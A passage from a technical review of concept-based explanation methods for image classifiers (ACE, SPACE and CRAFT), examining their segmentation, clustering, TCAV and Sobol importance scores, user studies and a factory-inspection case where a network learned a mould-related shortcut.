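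A second group of questions tested whether people found the concepts meaningful. Thirty participants saw four segments from one concept beside four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words.

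People agreed less on what to call a concept than on which segments belong together. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Nearly everyone had evidently noticed the same thing, but the names imply different explanations of what the network responds to. Showing a person from behind should weaken the network's response more if it responds to faces than if it responds to people in general. The segments alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Ghorbani and colleagues describe the names in their own figures as subjective interpretations.

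Neither test measures whether the network uses a concept, because people's answers would be the same even if the network's later layers ignored every cluster. In the police van class, for example, asphalt forms a coherent cluster that anyone could name, but it has little or no importance according to its TCAV score.

### Adding and deleting concepts

To check the TCAV scores against the network's behaviour, Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures that other researchers had designed for pixels. Let $C$ be the set of all concepts for a class $k$, let $x_A$ be a picture in which only the segments of the concepts in $A$ are visible, and let $f$ be the class that the network predicts. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set $A$ for which

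$$f(x_A) = k,$$

and the smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set $A$ whose removal changes the prediction:

$$f(x_{C \setminus A}) \neq k.$$

An exact search over 25 concepts would have to consider up to $2^{25}$ sets, or about 34 million. Ghorbani and colleagues instead added or deleted concepts in the order of their TCAV scores and tracked the accuracy. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the same 100 classes, segmented them as before, and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples.

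The five highest-scoring concepts were enough to restore about 80% of the original accuracy. When the researchers deleted those five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. In the earlier version, the top five restored about 90% of the accuracy, and deleting them lost 60–70%. In both versions, the researchers compared this highest-first order with a random order and the reverse order. In the earlier version, the five lowest-scoring concepts gave only about 20% accuracy, and random orders fell in between.

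This is better evidence of importance than the questionnaires because it measures the network's predictions. The gradients behind a TCAV score describe only tiny changes to an activation, yet the ranking also predicted the effect of removing whole regions from an image. However, the result applies to groups of concepts. It would hardly change if the third and fourth concepts swapped places, so it doesn't validate any single concept's score.

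Deletion also produces images unlike the complete photographs the network was trained on, so the network may misclassify them because of the holes rather than the missing content. Deleting concepts in random order partly controls for this, since it also leaves holes. But the experiment matches deletions by number of concepts rather than by area. If the highest-scoring concepts cover more of the image than the others, deleting five of them leaves larger holes than deleting five at random. Comparing deletions of equal area would separate the effect of hole size from the effect of the missing content.

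The three segmentations also overlap. Every pixel belongs to a coarse, a medium and a fine segment, and these may belong to different concepts. For example, deleting a coarse segment that shows the front of a van would also delete the fine segments for its lights and lettering.

### Pictures stitched from segments

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its important concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four highest-scoring concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the classes, including zebra, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. They give the rate for random guessing as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%. The error doesn't change the conclusion, since 40% is far above either figure.

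In the earlier version, the number of concepts stitched for each class was the one that gave the highest success rate. These rates averaged 39.6%, against 1% for images made from the five lowest-scoring concepts. Both kinds of image are equally strange, with scattered segments on a blank background, so strangeness alone can't explain the difference.

A success in this test is more informative than a failure. If the network labels scattered pieces of striped skin "zebra", it doesn't need the animal's outline. Ghorbani and colleagues link this to other research in which networks relied on texture and small local features. A failure could mean that the network needs the whole shape, or just that the segments were arranged awkwardly.

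The failures still show a limit of the TCAV score. For police vans, bullet trains and jinrikishas (two-wheeled carts pulled by a person), the success rate in the earlier version was close to zero. The tyre and the police logo rank high for police vans, but the network rarely recognises a van from scattered pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues infer that it also needs the object's general structure. ACE has no concept for that structure, because its clusters don't record how segments fit together.

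### Jerseys, grass and carousel lights

Many of the rankings match what people would expect, such as lava for volcanoes and the word "Police" for police vans. Others are more surprising, such as the basketball class, where the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them, so a network could learn to predict "basketball" from jerseys and rarely be wrong on pictures like these.

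The frequency of jerseys explains how the network could have come to use them, but not why they outrank the ball, which is in every picture of the class according to the earlier version. One possible reason is that a picture usually has one ball but may have several players, so the jersey cluster has more segments and may give a cleaner CAV. The TCAV score also ignores magnitude, so a higher score doesn't mean that a jersey raises the basketball logit by more than a ball does.

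The network classified images stitched together from jersey segments as basketball, which is separate evidence that jerseys matter. Together with the TCAV ranking, this makes it likely that the network uses jerseys. Only the ranking supports the claim that it uses them more than the ball. Pictures of jerseys without a ball, and of a ball without jerseys, would test that claim directly.

A result for the European gallinule, a water bird, needs similar caution. In the earlier version, grass in the background had a TCAV score of 0.73, while parts of the bird scored only 0.46. Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the grass was much more important to the network's prediction and that the network might not recognise the bird reliably elsewhere. But they also suggested that this class would have benefited from a segment containing the entire bird. If the segmentation never produced a good segment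 of the bird, the low score could be due to a poor concept rather than a flaw in the network. ACE ranks only the concepts it extracts, so the feature with the most influence on the prediction may not be on the list.

ACE can also separate the parts of a complex object. For example, the lights of a carousel scored higher than its seats. ACE's advantage is clearest for findings like this, because a person choosing concepts for TCAV might have tested only "carousel horses" and missed the lights.

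### Which clusters pass a significance test

The main text of the published paper gives no p-values for individual concepts and describes no significance test. In the earlier version, Ghorbani and colleagues compare the TCAV scores of each concept with those of random concepts, and an asterisk in their figures marks the concepts that did not differ. According to *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, which uses the same procedure, the test is a two-sided t-test.

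The appendix to the earlier version lists the filters for a cluster's size and frequency but no p-value threshold. In *ACE*, the instructions for their released code, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) recommend training each concept's CAVs against more than 20 random sets of pictures and use 40 in their example, but they don't give a threshold either. Without one, a reader can't judge how strict the test was. None of these documents reports how many of the 2,500 clusters failed the test or mentions a correction for testing so many.

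The number of random sets also affects the outcome. If the averages and standard deviations stay the same, a concept's p-value would fall from 0.08 after 20 sets to about 0.01 after 40.

Some users of the method skip the significance test, and *ConceptExplainer* presents it as an optional way to remove meaningless clusters. Skipping it is riskier for ACE than for ordinary TCAV. With TCAV, a person has at least a reason to suspect that a concept matters, such as stripes for zebras, whereas k-means in ACE returns 25 clusters for any class, whether or not the network uses any of them.

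### Limits of segments as concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE is limited by the quality of its segmentation and clustering and, above all, by how well the network's activations measure similarity. They chose SLIC because it is fast and works at any resolution, although some of its segments are meaningless and others mix several objects or textures. Neural networks trained for segmentation would give cleaner segments but take more computing power, and most of them can't segment at several resolutions.

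ACE's similarity measure works best for classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and aspect ratio, because ACE enlarges and stretches the segments before comparing them. If a classifier isn't robust, two wheels of different sizes may land in different clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues say that resizing "works fine in practice" on ImageNet. Their evidence is that the final clusters look coherent, but those clusters exclude the segments that ACE trimmed. The assumption of robustness is harder to defend in a factory or a hospital, where the meaning of a mark may depend on its size.

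Concepts are also easy to name in everyday photographs, where most people can recognise a wheel or a jersey from a fragment. Few people could name a cluster of tissue segments, and *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* warns that concepts extracted automatically from microscope images may be neither intuitive nor meaningful.

ACE also treats a concept as a group of neighbouring pixels, so it can't extract concepts such as the number of wheels on a vehicle or the position of a rider above a horse. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same settings for every class, although a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. They tested the method only on images and left text for future work.

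K-means clustering also restricts each segment to exactly one concept, so a segment of a red, striped jersey can join a red cluster or a striped one, but not both. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest dictionary learning as a possible improvement. It describes each activation as a weighted sum of several building blocks, so the same segment could count partly as red and partly as striped. They also expect such a method to depend less on image segmentation.

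## Square patches in factory inspection (SPACE)

ACE enlarges every segment to the network's input size, so a small hole and a large hole can reach the network at nearly the same size. This discards useful information on a production line, where a fixed camera photographs every part from the same distance. A hole of one size may belong to the design, while a hole of another size is a defect. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) developed *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* for such images. SPACE keeps ACE's order of steps and its final TCAV test, but changes how it extracts, resizes and clusters the patches and how it builds the random concepts for the test.

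Segments cause a second problem in these images, because their borders follow edges and many defects are edges. A segment's border may run along a crack in concrete, so that grey padding replaces the surface around the crack. SPACE instead cuts each image into a grid of $n_s$ by $n_s$ squares, whose borders don't depend on what the image shows. With $n_s = 18$, an image 900 pixels wide is cut into 324 squares, each 50 pixels wide.

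### Ranking the squares with Grad-CAM

Most of these squares show plain background. SPACE discards them before clustering, using a heatmap technique that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. The technique starts from the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are the grids of numbers that its filters produce. For each map $A^f$, Grad-CAM computes how fast the class logit $z_k$ changes with the number at each position $p$, and averages these gradients over all $D$ positions:

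$$\alpha_f = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{p} \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A^f_p}$$

It then adds up the maps with these averages as weights and replaces negative sums with zero:

$$M_p = \max\left(0, \sum_f \alpha_f A^f_p\right)$$

The result is a coarse heatmap, which Grad-CAM stretches to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to features such as object parts while its maps still record positions. SPACE uses this layer too.

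SPACE gives each square $P$ a patch score, the sum of the heatmap values $S_i$ in the square divided by the number of pixels where the value is not zero:

$$\psi(P) = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} S_i}{|\{i \in P : S_i > 0\}|}$$

If one square has 4 non-zero pixels that sum to 2.0 and another has 100 that sum to 20, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.2. The first ranks higher even though its total is a tenth as large. Dividing by all the pixels in the square would reverse the order. Dividing by only the non-zero pixels suits small defects such as pinholes, which may occupy only a few pixels. In their experiments, Posada-Moreno and colleagues kept the top 10% of squares in each picture.

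They expect the score to be robust to noisy heatmaps. Low values spread over a whole square do not add up to a high score, but a square with a single stray pixel of 0.6 would score higher than both squares in the example. Such pixels should be rare, because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map, which tends to spread high values over neighbouring pixels.

Averaging the gradients is a more serious weakness. Suppose a filter responds to holes, and a hole in the top half of the picture raises the network's "defective" score but one in the bottom half has no effect. If the gradient is 2 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half, the average is 1. Grad-CAM applies that average to the whole picture, so it highlights both holes equally. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying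 each activation by its own gradient instead.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested heatmaps on a network that could not use the bottom 24% of its input. They had set the weights that would carry this information to zero, and the network still placed the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses for 87% of pictures. On two sets of 100 pictures, each showing one animal above another of the same class, the unusable strip held on average about 22% of the Grad-CAM heatmap's magnitude. HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, put nothing there, but it left 61% of the picture blank, including parts the network could use.

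The size of this risk for SPACE depends on the network. Draelos and Carin prove that the error disappears at the last convolutional layer if the network afterwards only averages over positions and forms one weighted sum, because every position in a map then has the same gradient. Two of the networks in the SPACE experiments, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, end this way. The third, VGG-16, ends with several dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, so its heatmaps may highlight squares that do not affect its output. TCAV may later give such squares a low score, but SPACE cannot recover a useful square that Grad-CAM ranked below the top 10%.

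### Tiling and clustering

The network's input must be a full-sized picture, so SPACE fills one with copies of the square, $n_s$ across and $n_s$ down. Tiling keeps a 5-pixel-wide pinhole in a 50-pixel square at its original size, whereas enlarging the square to 900 pixels would make the pinhole 90 pixels wide and blur its outline.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues justify tiling by how convolutional layers work. Each number in such a layer depends only on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. If a tile is larger than the region needed to encode a feature, the layer should encode the feature much as it does in the original image. This argument is convincing for a single position in a convolutional layer, but weaker for the dense layer closest to the output, which they used for clustering and TCAV and which combines information from the whole image. Tiling preserves a feature's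 size but changes how many times it appears. A defective part may have one pinhole while its tiled square has 324, so the activation may still be far from any that a real part produces.

Tiling also creates artificial edges where the copies meet. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against SPACE when the real images contain similar discontinuities. They consider this rare in quality control, particularly if engineers trained the network on random crops or mixtures of pictures, which also contain abrupt borders. The edges are almost invisible when the square shows plain concrete, but a square with a diagonal crack produces a grid of broken lines. A network that detects cracks might treat the broken ends as further evidence of damage.

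SPACE first applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations of the tiled pictures. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and SPACE keeps the first 30. This removes redundant numbers and speeds up clustering. SPACE then clusters the pictures with OPTICS, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. OPTICS visits the points one by one, always moving to the point that is easiest to reach from those already visited, and records the distance. Runs of short distances form clusters, and points that are hard to reach can remain outside every cluster.

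Seven points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30 illustrate how OPTICS clusters. If it starts at 0 and requires at least two points for a dense region, it records distances of 1, 1, 8, 1, 1 and 18. The first three points form one cluster and the next three another, while the point at 30 remains unassigned. K-means with two centres would do worse, because merging the first six points and giving the outlier its own cluster yields the smallest total squared distance. SPACE applies the same principle as this example, but measures distance as the sum of absolute differences along the 30 directions (the Manhattan distance).

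### What the random patches control for

The control set matters because a CAV represents any difference between the concept's examples and the control examples. In ACE, the concept's examples are enlarged segments, often blurred and padded with grey, and the control examples are whole random pictures. A linear classifier can separate these two groups by the blur and padding alone, whatever the segments show.

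A toy example shows how enlarging and padding only the crack segments can distort the TCAV score. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $a_1$ for cracks and $a_2$ for the effect of enlarging and padding, and the logit for "cracked" is $2a_1 - a_2$. Whole random pictures average (0, 0), and enlarged crack segments average (1, 3). For simplicity, the CAV here is the difference between the averages, (1, 3), divided by its length. The sensitivity is then $(2 - 3)/\sqrt{10}$, or about −0.3, for every picture, so the crack concept has a TCAV score of 0 even though cracks raise the logit. If the random examples were also enlarged and padded, they would average (0, 3). The difference would then be (1, 0), the sensitivity 2 and the score 1.

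The error can also go the other way. If the logit were just $a_2$, any enlarged segment would score 1 against whole pictures, even one that showed nothing relevant. ACE's significance test can't detect this, because its control scores come from comparing whole random pictures with each other and so don't reflect the effect of enlarging segments.

SPACE builds its random concepts from squares of the same size, cropped at random from pictures of the other classes and tiled in the same way. Each CAV separates a sample of the concept's tiled squares from a sample of these random ones. For the control group of the two-sided t-test, SPACE compares random concepts with each other. Both sides of every comparison now contain tiled squares, so the effects of cropping and tiling should no longer be mistaken for a concept, except to the extent that the joins are more visible in some squares than in others.

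The two sides still differ in class. Suppose a factory photographed its defective parts in slightly warmer light. Every square from a defective part, even one that shows only a screw, would then be warmer in color than the random squares. If the network had learned to use the light, the screw concept could get a high score and a small p-value because of the light. An engineer who looked at the concept's examples would probably conclude that the network relies on screws.

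Random squares from the same class would remove this difference, since they would be equally warm. The null hypothesis would then be that the concept has no more effect than other content from the same class. But where a defect fills much of the picture, as cracks often do, many of the random squares would contain it, which would weaken the contrast. An analyst could run both tests and look for concepts that pass both.

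The Grad-CAM ranking creates another difference, because the concept's squares are the top 10% of their pictures while the random squares are unranked. SPACE therefore selects squares where the gradients suggest a positive effect on the logit, then uses gradients again to test for that effect. Some of the clusters would probably beat unranked squares even if OPTICS had grouped the squares badly. The comparison would be fairer if SPACE ranked the other classes' squares for the same logit and drew the random squares from the top 10%.

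### Cracks, stained nuts and leather

Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared SPACE with ACE on three public datasets, using VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 and training each network with ten random seeds. They explained the classes for cracked concrete, metal nuts with coloured stains, and leather with a red mark. They judged from each concept's examples whether it was aligned with the task, for instance whether a concept for "cracked" showed cracks. The table gives the average share of aligned concepts for ACE with its original three segmentations and for SPACE with the grids they tried.

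| Dataset | Network | ACE | SPACE, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Concrete | ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Concrete | DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Metal nuts | VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.57–1.00 |
| Metal nuts | ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Metal nuts | DenseNet-121 | 0.36 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Leather | VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.38–0.58 |
| Leather | ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.45 |
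| Leather | DenseNet-121 | 0.09 | 0.53–1.00 |

SPACE has the higher share in every row, whichever grid it uses. The advantage is small for VGG-16 on concrete, and on leather both methods often miss the red mark. Grid size also matters a great deal. For stained nuts and DenseNet-121, the share falls from 1.00 with a 5 by 5 grid to 0.43 with an 8 by 8 grid. Posada-Moreno and colleagues warn that squares smaller than the relevant features give poor results, so an analyst needs some idea of a defect's size before looking for it.

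The share of aligned concepts also favours a method that returns few concepts. On the metal nuts, SPACE found only one or two concepts on average, while ACE found about ten, of which two to four were aligned. ACE therefore returned more aligned concepts in total, along with many irrelevant ones. SPACE found so few partly because it had little data. There were only 22 pictures of stained nuts, so keeping 10% of the squares in a 5 by 5 grid left about 55 squares to cluster.

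The people who designed SPACE also judged alignment, and they could tell the methods apart because one produces squares and the other irregular segments. They argue that cracks and stains are easy to recognise, and for the nuts they had masks marking the defects, so bias in individual judgements is a smaller concern than the measure itself. The measure counts a concept as aligned if it shows what people want the network to use. If a network relied on a serial number, a method that correctly revealed this would lose points.

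The importance scores come from a smaller set of example runs. On concrete, with a 99.9% accurate VGG-16 network, two SPACE runs each found a single concept, cracks, with a significant score of 1.0. Three ACE runs produced scores of at most 0.61, and over 48% of their concepts scored 0. About 80% of the ACE concepts showed plain concrete, for which a score of 0 is reasonable, since making a picture more like plain concrete should lower the logit for "cracked". But most of ACE's crack concepts also scored close to 0, which is evidence against the method.

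Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the segmentation, padding and resizing, as in the toy example. The random pictures used as controls could also contribute. They describe ACE's as coming from the whole dataset, half of which shows cracks, while SPACE's exclude the class under inspection. If they drew the pictures this way here, ACE had to separate crack segments from a set in which half the pictures also showed cracks. This would hardly matter on ImageNet, where the class under inspection is one of 1,000.

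A score of 1.0 is also less informative here than in an earlier layer. If only a weighted sum lies between the chosen dense layer and the logit, each run can only score 0 or 1, as at Inception's last convolutional layer. The two SPACE runs were not typical either. One used a 6 by 6 grid, and SPACE found 11 concepts with that grid on average over the ten VGG-16 networks.

The metal nuts gave more varied results. A 7 by 7 grid produced three concepts, all significant and with high scores. A 14 by 14 grid produced eighteen, most with high scores, but one wasn't significant and another lowered the logit for "stained". Some of the important concepts showed dark metal without any stain, which could indicate a bias in the network. ACE found the red stains with 15 or 200 segments per picture but missed them with 50.

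Posada-Moreno and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that all suit SPACE, with scarce data, small defects or features whose size matters, and they recommend the method only for such cases. In ordinary photographs, where the same object appears at many distances, preserving size could split one concept into several. SPACE also differs from ACE in its patches, ranking, resizing, clustering and control set, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped most. Running ACE with enlarged and padded random segments as its control set would at least isolate the effect of the control.

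### Letters on cast metal

The most useful result came from a real inspection system. The company Deevio supplied front and back photographs of a cast metal part, 139 of sound parts and 141 of defective ones. The main defect was pinholes, tiny pores that form during casting. The network classified every test picture correctly, which would normally suggest it was ready for use.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran SPACE on the "defective" class, finding seven concepts with a 9 by 9 grid and eight with an 18 by 18 grid. One concept in each run wasn't significant, and the others scored between 0.71 and 1.0. Pinholes were among the top two concepts both times. But other significant concepts showed a yellow line along an edge of the part, or letters on its back, neither of which is a defect.

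A domain expert explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with slightly different shapes and identifying letters. The network could therefore recognise the mould instead of the defect. This is a target leak, in which the data contain a clue to the label that won't be available in real use. The test pictures contained the same clue, so perfect accuracy on them couldn't reveal the problem. In production, such a network might reject sound parts from one mould and accept parts with pinholes from the other.

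An engineer using ACE would have received only part of this warning. ACE found large segments with the yellow lines but no concept specific to pinholes, and its scores were mostly low. The engineer might have concluded that the network used only the yellow lines. Enlarging the segments could explain why ACE found no pinhole concept, since small segments become badly blurred and large ones contain too much besides the pinhole.

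The expert's account is strong evidence that the data contained a leak. The evidence that the network used the leak is weaker, because it rests on TCAV scores that used random squares from sound parts. Those parts came from the other mould, so any square from a defective part could differ from the random squares in the texture or shape of the metal. The pinhole concept's high score could therefore partly reflect the metal around the holes. Random squares from defective parts would help to separate the effect of the holes from that of the surrounding metal.

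Changing the pictures would be a more direct test. Engineers could cover the letters and yellow lines and check whether the network still recognised the defective parts, or photograph sound parts from the mould that had produced the defective ones. Posada-Moreno and colleagues report that finding the leak made it possible to correct the problem, but don't report results from a corrected network.

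## Factoring the activations of image crops (CRAFT)

The k-means clustering in ACE assigns each segment to exactly one concept. Matrix factorisation instead describes each patch as a weighted sum of several concepts. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses this factorisation and replaces the TCAV score with a measure of how much the output varies when a concept's weight changes.

### Amounts instead of clusters

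Take a layer with three numbers, where red has the direction (1, 0, 1) and stripes have the direction (0, 1, 1). A patch of a red, striped jersey with the activation (2, 1, 3) is then two parts red and one part stripes:

$$2\,(1, 0, 1) + 1\,(0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3)$$

K-means with these two directions as its centres would assign the patch to red, the closer centre, and lose the stripes.

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for the directions and the amounts together. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the activations of $n$ patches, NMF solves

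$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - U V^\top \rVert_F^2$$

where each column of $V$ is a concept's direction, each row of $U$ holds the amounts in one patch, and the norm adds up the squared differences over all entries. Fel and colleagues call the columns of $V$ CAVs, although no comparison examples are involved. Because nothing can be negative, concepts can only add to one another. PCA, which SPACE uses to compress activations, allows negative amounts, so it might describe a patch as "minus two parts wheel", which is hard to illustrate with example pictures.

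*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) had already used NMF to explain classifiers. Its method, ICE, keeps the images whole and treats each position in a late convolutional layer's activation grid as a row of $A$. The method is "invertible" because multiplying the amounts by the directions gives an approximate activation, which the rest of the network can classify. The difference between the resulting output and the original measures how much information the explanation has lost. With 5 to 50 concepts per class, on ImageNet and on a set of 200 bird species, PCA stayed closest to the original output, NMF came close to PCA, and clustering did worst.

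Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. They divided 157 participants into nine groups of about 17. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and pictures | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
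| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings, with Bonferroni-corrected p-values below 0.001. It beat clustering significantly only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019, against 0.159 and 1.00 in the other two). There is therefore good evidence for choosing NMF over PCA, but the case for choosing it over clustering depends more on reconstruction than on what people can recognise. The clustering also grouped grid positions rather than segments, so the study didn't test ACE itself.

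### From crops to concept directions

CRAFT starts from all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because leaving out the errors could hide the biases that an analyst most wants to find. It then takes random crops from these images and enlarges each one to the network's input size. The crops need no grey padding, and Fel and colleagues argue that modern networks have seen many crops in training. This answers the objection to padding, but enlarging the crops still loses their original size, which SPACE uses tiling to preserve.

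For each crop, CRAFT collects the activation averaged over positions. NMF requires the activations to be non-negative, as they are in any layer that replaces negative values with zero. Fel and colleagues extract 25 concepts in all their experiments. To describe a new image, they keep the concept directions fixed and find the non-negative amounts of each that best reconstruct the image's activation.

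The CRAFT paper criticises ICE for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of ICE, in which all positions share one set of directions. A clearer difference is that a row of $A$ describes a single grid position in ICE and a whole crop in CRAFT.

NMF can have several equally good solutions. Suppose the only patches are (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3). The red and stripes directions reconstruct both perfectly, but so do the two activations themselves, used as directions. Each patch is a mixture under the first solution and a pure example of its own concept under the second. Adding a purely red patch, (1, 0, 1), would rule out the second solution, because reconstructing that patch would require a negative amount of one direction, which NMF doesn't allow. Varied crops help, but don't guarantee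 a unique answer. Solving NMF exactly is also too slow in general, so CRAFT alternates between improving the amounts and improving the directions until it reaches a local minimum. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a guarantee and report low variance between runs.

### Splitting a concept that is too broad

Near the output, a network tends to produce similar activations for everything in a class, since its last step only has to separate classes. A direction from a late layer may therefore mix several things that people would consider distinct. When an analyst can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and runs NMF again on their activations at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts.

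Fel and colleagues tested this splitting step on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who don't. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class, four of which shared a concept, and had to pick the odd one out. The machine-learning group was right 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts (p = 0.18). The other group was right 61.1% and 67.0% of the time (p = 0.043). Splitting may help a little, but the evidence is weak. These rates are far below the 99% in ACE's odd-one-out test, though the two tests used different pictures and questions.

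In a second task, participants chose whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or with the sub-concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time, with p-values below 0.001. However, participants might prefer any narrower set of similar crops. Splitting the concept again at the same layer would have been a useful control, because it would separate the benefit of using an earlier layer from that of using a smaller set.

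### Mapping a concept back to pixels

An analyst may also want to know where in a picture a concept occurs. Grad-CAM and similar techniques could show this, but they need the gradient of the concept's amount. A program cannot differentiate the amount directly because it comes from a search for the best fit.

CRAFT avoids this problem by differentiating the conditions that the best fit must satisfy, a technique called implicit differentiation. In the jersey example, raising the first number of the activation from 2 to 3 changes the best amount of red from 2 to about 2.67 and the best amount of stripes from 1 to about 0.67. CRAFT combines these rates of change with the ordinary gradients of the network's earlier layers to produce a heatmap for each concept.

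Fel and colleagues illustrate the maps with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were a dirt-like one on the ground and one resembling ski pants on the astronaut's legs. The researchers suggest that the network learned the second from pictures of people clearing snow. This explanation is plausible and more specific than an ordinary heatmap, but the concept names are the researchers' interpretation. Changing the ground or the trousers in the photograph would test the explanation.

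### Sobol indices

Fel and colleagues object to the TCAV score because gradients in large networks are noisy, especially far from the output. They measure importance by varying the amounts instead. For a picture with amounts $u$, they draw a mask $m$ of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, multiply each amount by its own number, and compute the output

$$y = g_k\big((u \odot m)\, V^\top\big)$$

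where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask value of 0 removes a concept and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. Sobol indices, which come from the statistical field of sensitivity analysis, divide up the variance of $y$. The first-order index of concept $i$ is the share due to that concept alone, and the total index adds its interactions with other concepts:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid m_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid m_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

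Here $m_{\sim i}$ stands for all the mask values except the one for concept $i$. CRAFT uses the total index.

Suppose the output is the product of two concept amounts, $y = u_1 u_2$, each independently uniform between 0 and 1. Its variance is $1/9 - 1/16 = 7/144$. For a given $u_1$, the average output is $u_1/2$, and the variance of this average is $3/144$, so the first-order index of the first concept is 3/7. For a given $u_2$, the variance caused by $u_1$ is $u_2^2/12$, which averages $4/144$, so the total index is 4/7. The second concept has the same indices. The difference of 1/7 between the total and first-order indices is due to the interaction between the concepts, which exists because changing one amount has no effect when the other is zero. Both total indices include this interaction, so they add up to 8/7 instead of 1.

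TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1 here, because raising either amount raises the output. It would also give both a score of 1 if the output were $10u_1 + 0.1u_2$, while the Sobol indices would be about 0.9999 and 0.0001. Sobol indices measure the size of a concept's effect but not its direction. For $u_1 - u_2$, both indices are 1/2, although the first concept raises the output and the second lowers it. TCAV would give them scores of 1 and 0. An analyst who sees only a high Sobol index can't tell whether the concept is evidence for the class or against it.

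The masks also vary each concept independently, although concepts often occur together in real images. Some of the resulting activations, such as one with a lot of "saw blade" and no "chainsaw engine", may be unlike those of any real image.

### Experiments with people and with the network

The main human experiment tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

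| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap technique | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The husky result is impressive, with participants averaging about 94% accuracy with CRAFT, compared with 62% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap is too small to mean much with groups of 24 to 32 people, especially as the scores have no error bars or p-values. For foxes, participants who saw any of the concept explanations did worse than those who saw none. Fel and colleagues list participants only for the two versions of CRAFT and for ACE, so the heatmap scores probably come from the earlier study whose design they followed. They also report a total of 84 participants for the husky task, but the group sizes add up to 76.

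CRAFT without maps still beat ACE on all three tasks. The two methods differ in their patches, concept extraction and importance scores, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped.

In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues directly compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores as measures of concept importance. They removed concepts from the activations of a ResNet-50 in order of importance and tracked the logit, then did the reverse by adding concepts to an empty activation. They used 100,000 ImageNet images for each of five random seeds. The logit fell and recovered faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. The same was true when they extracted concepts with PCA and two other methods.

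This supports using Sobol indices to rank concepts, though the test favors them over TCAV scores. Both the index and the test reduce the amount of a concept and measure the classifier's output, while a TCAV score reflects only the effect of a tiny step along the concept's direction.

### One framework for extraction and importance

In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues treat k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as solutions to one problem, dictionary learning. All four methods fit $U$ and $V$ so that $UV^\top$ is close to $A$, but under different restrictions. K-means allows one concept per patch, with an amount of exactly 1. PCA requires perpendicular directions, and NMF allows no negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder computes the amounts with a small neural network and allows only a few to be nonzero.

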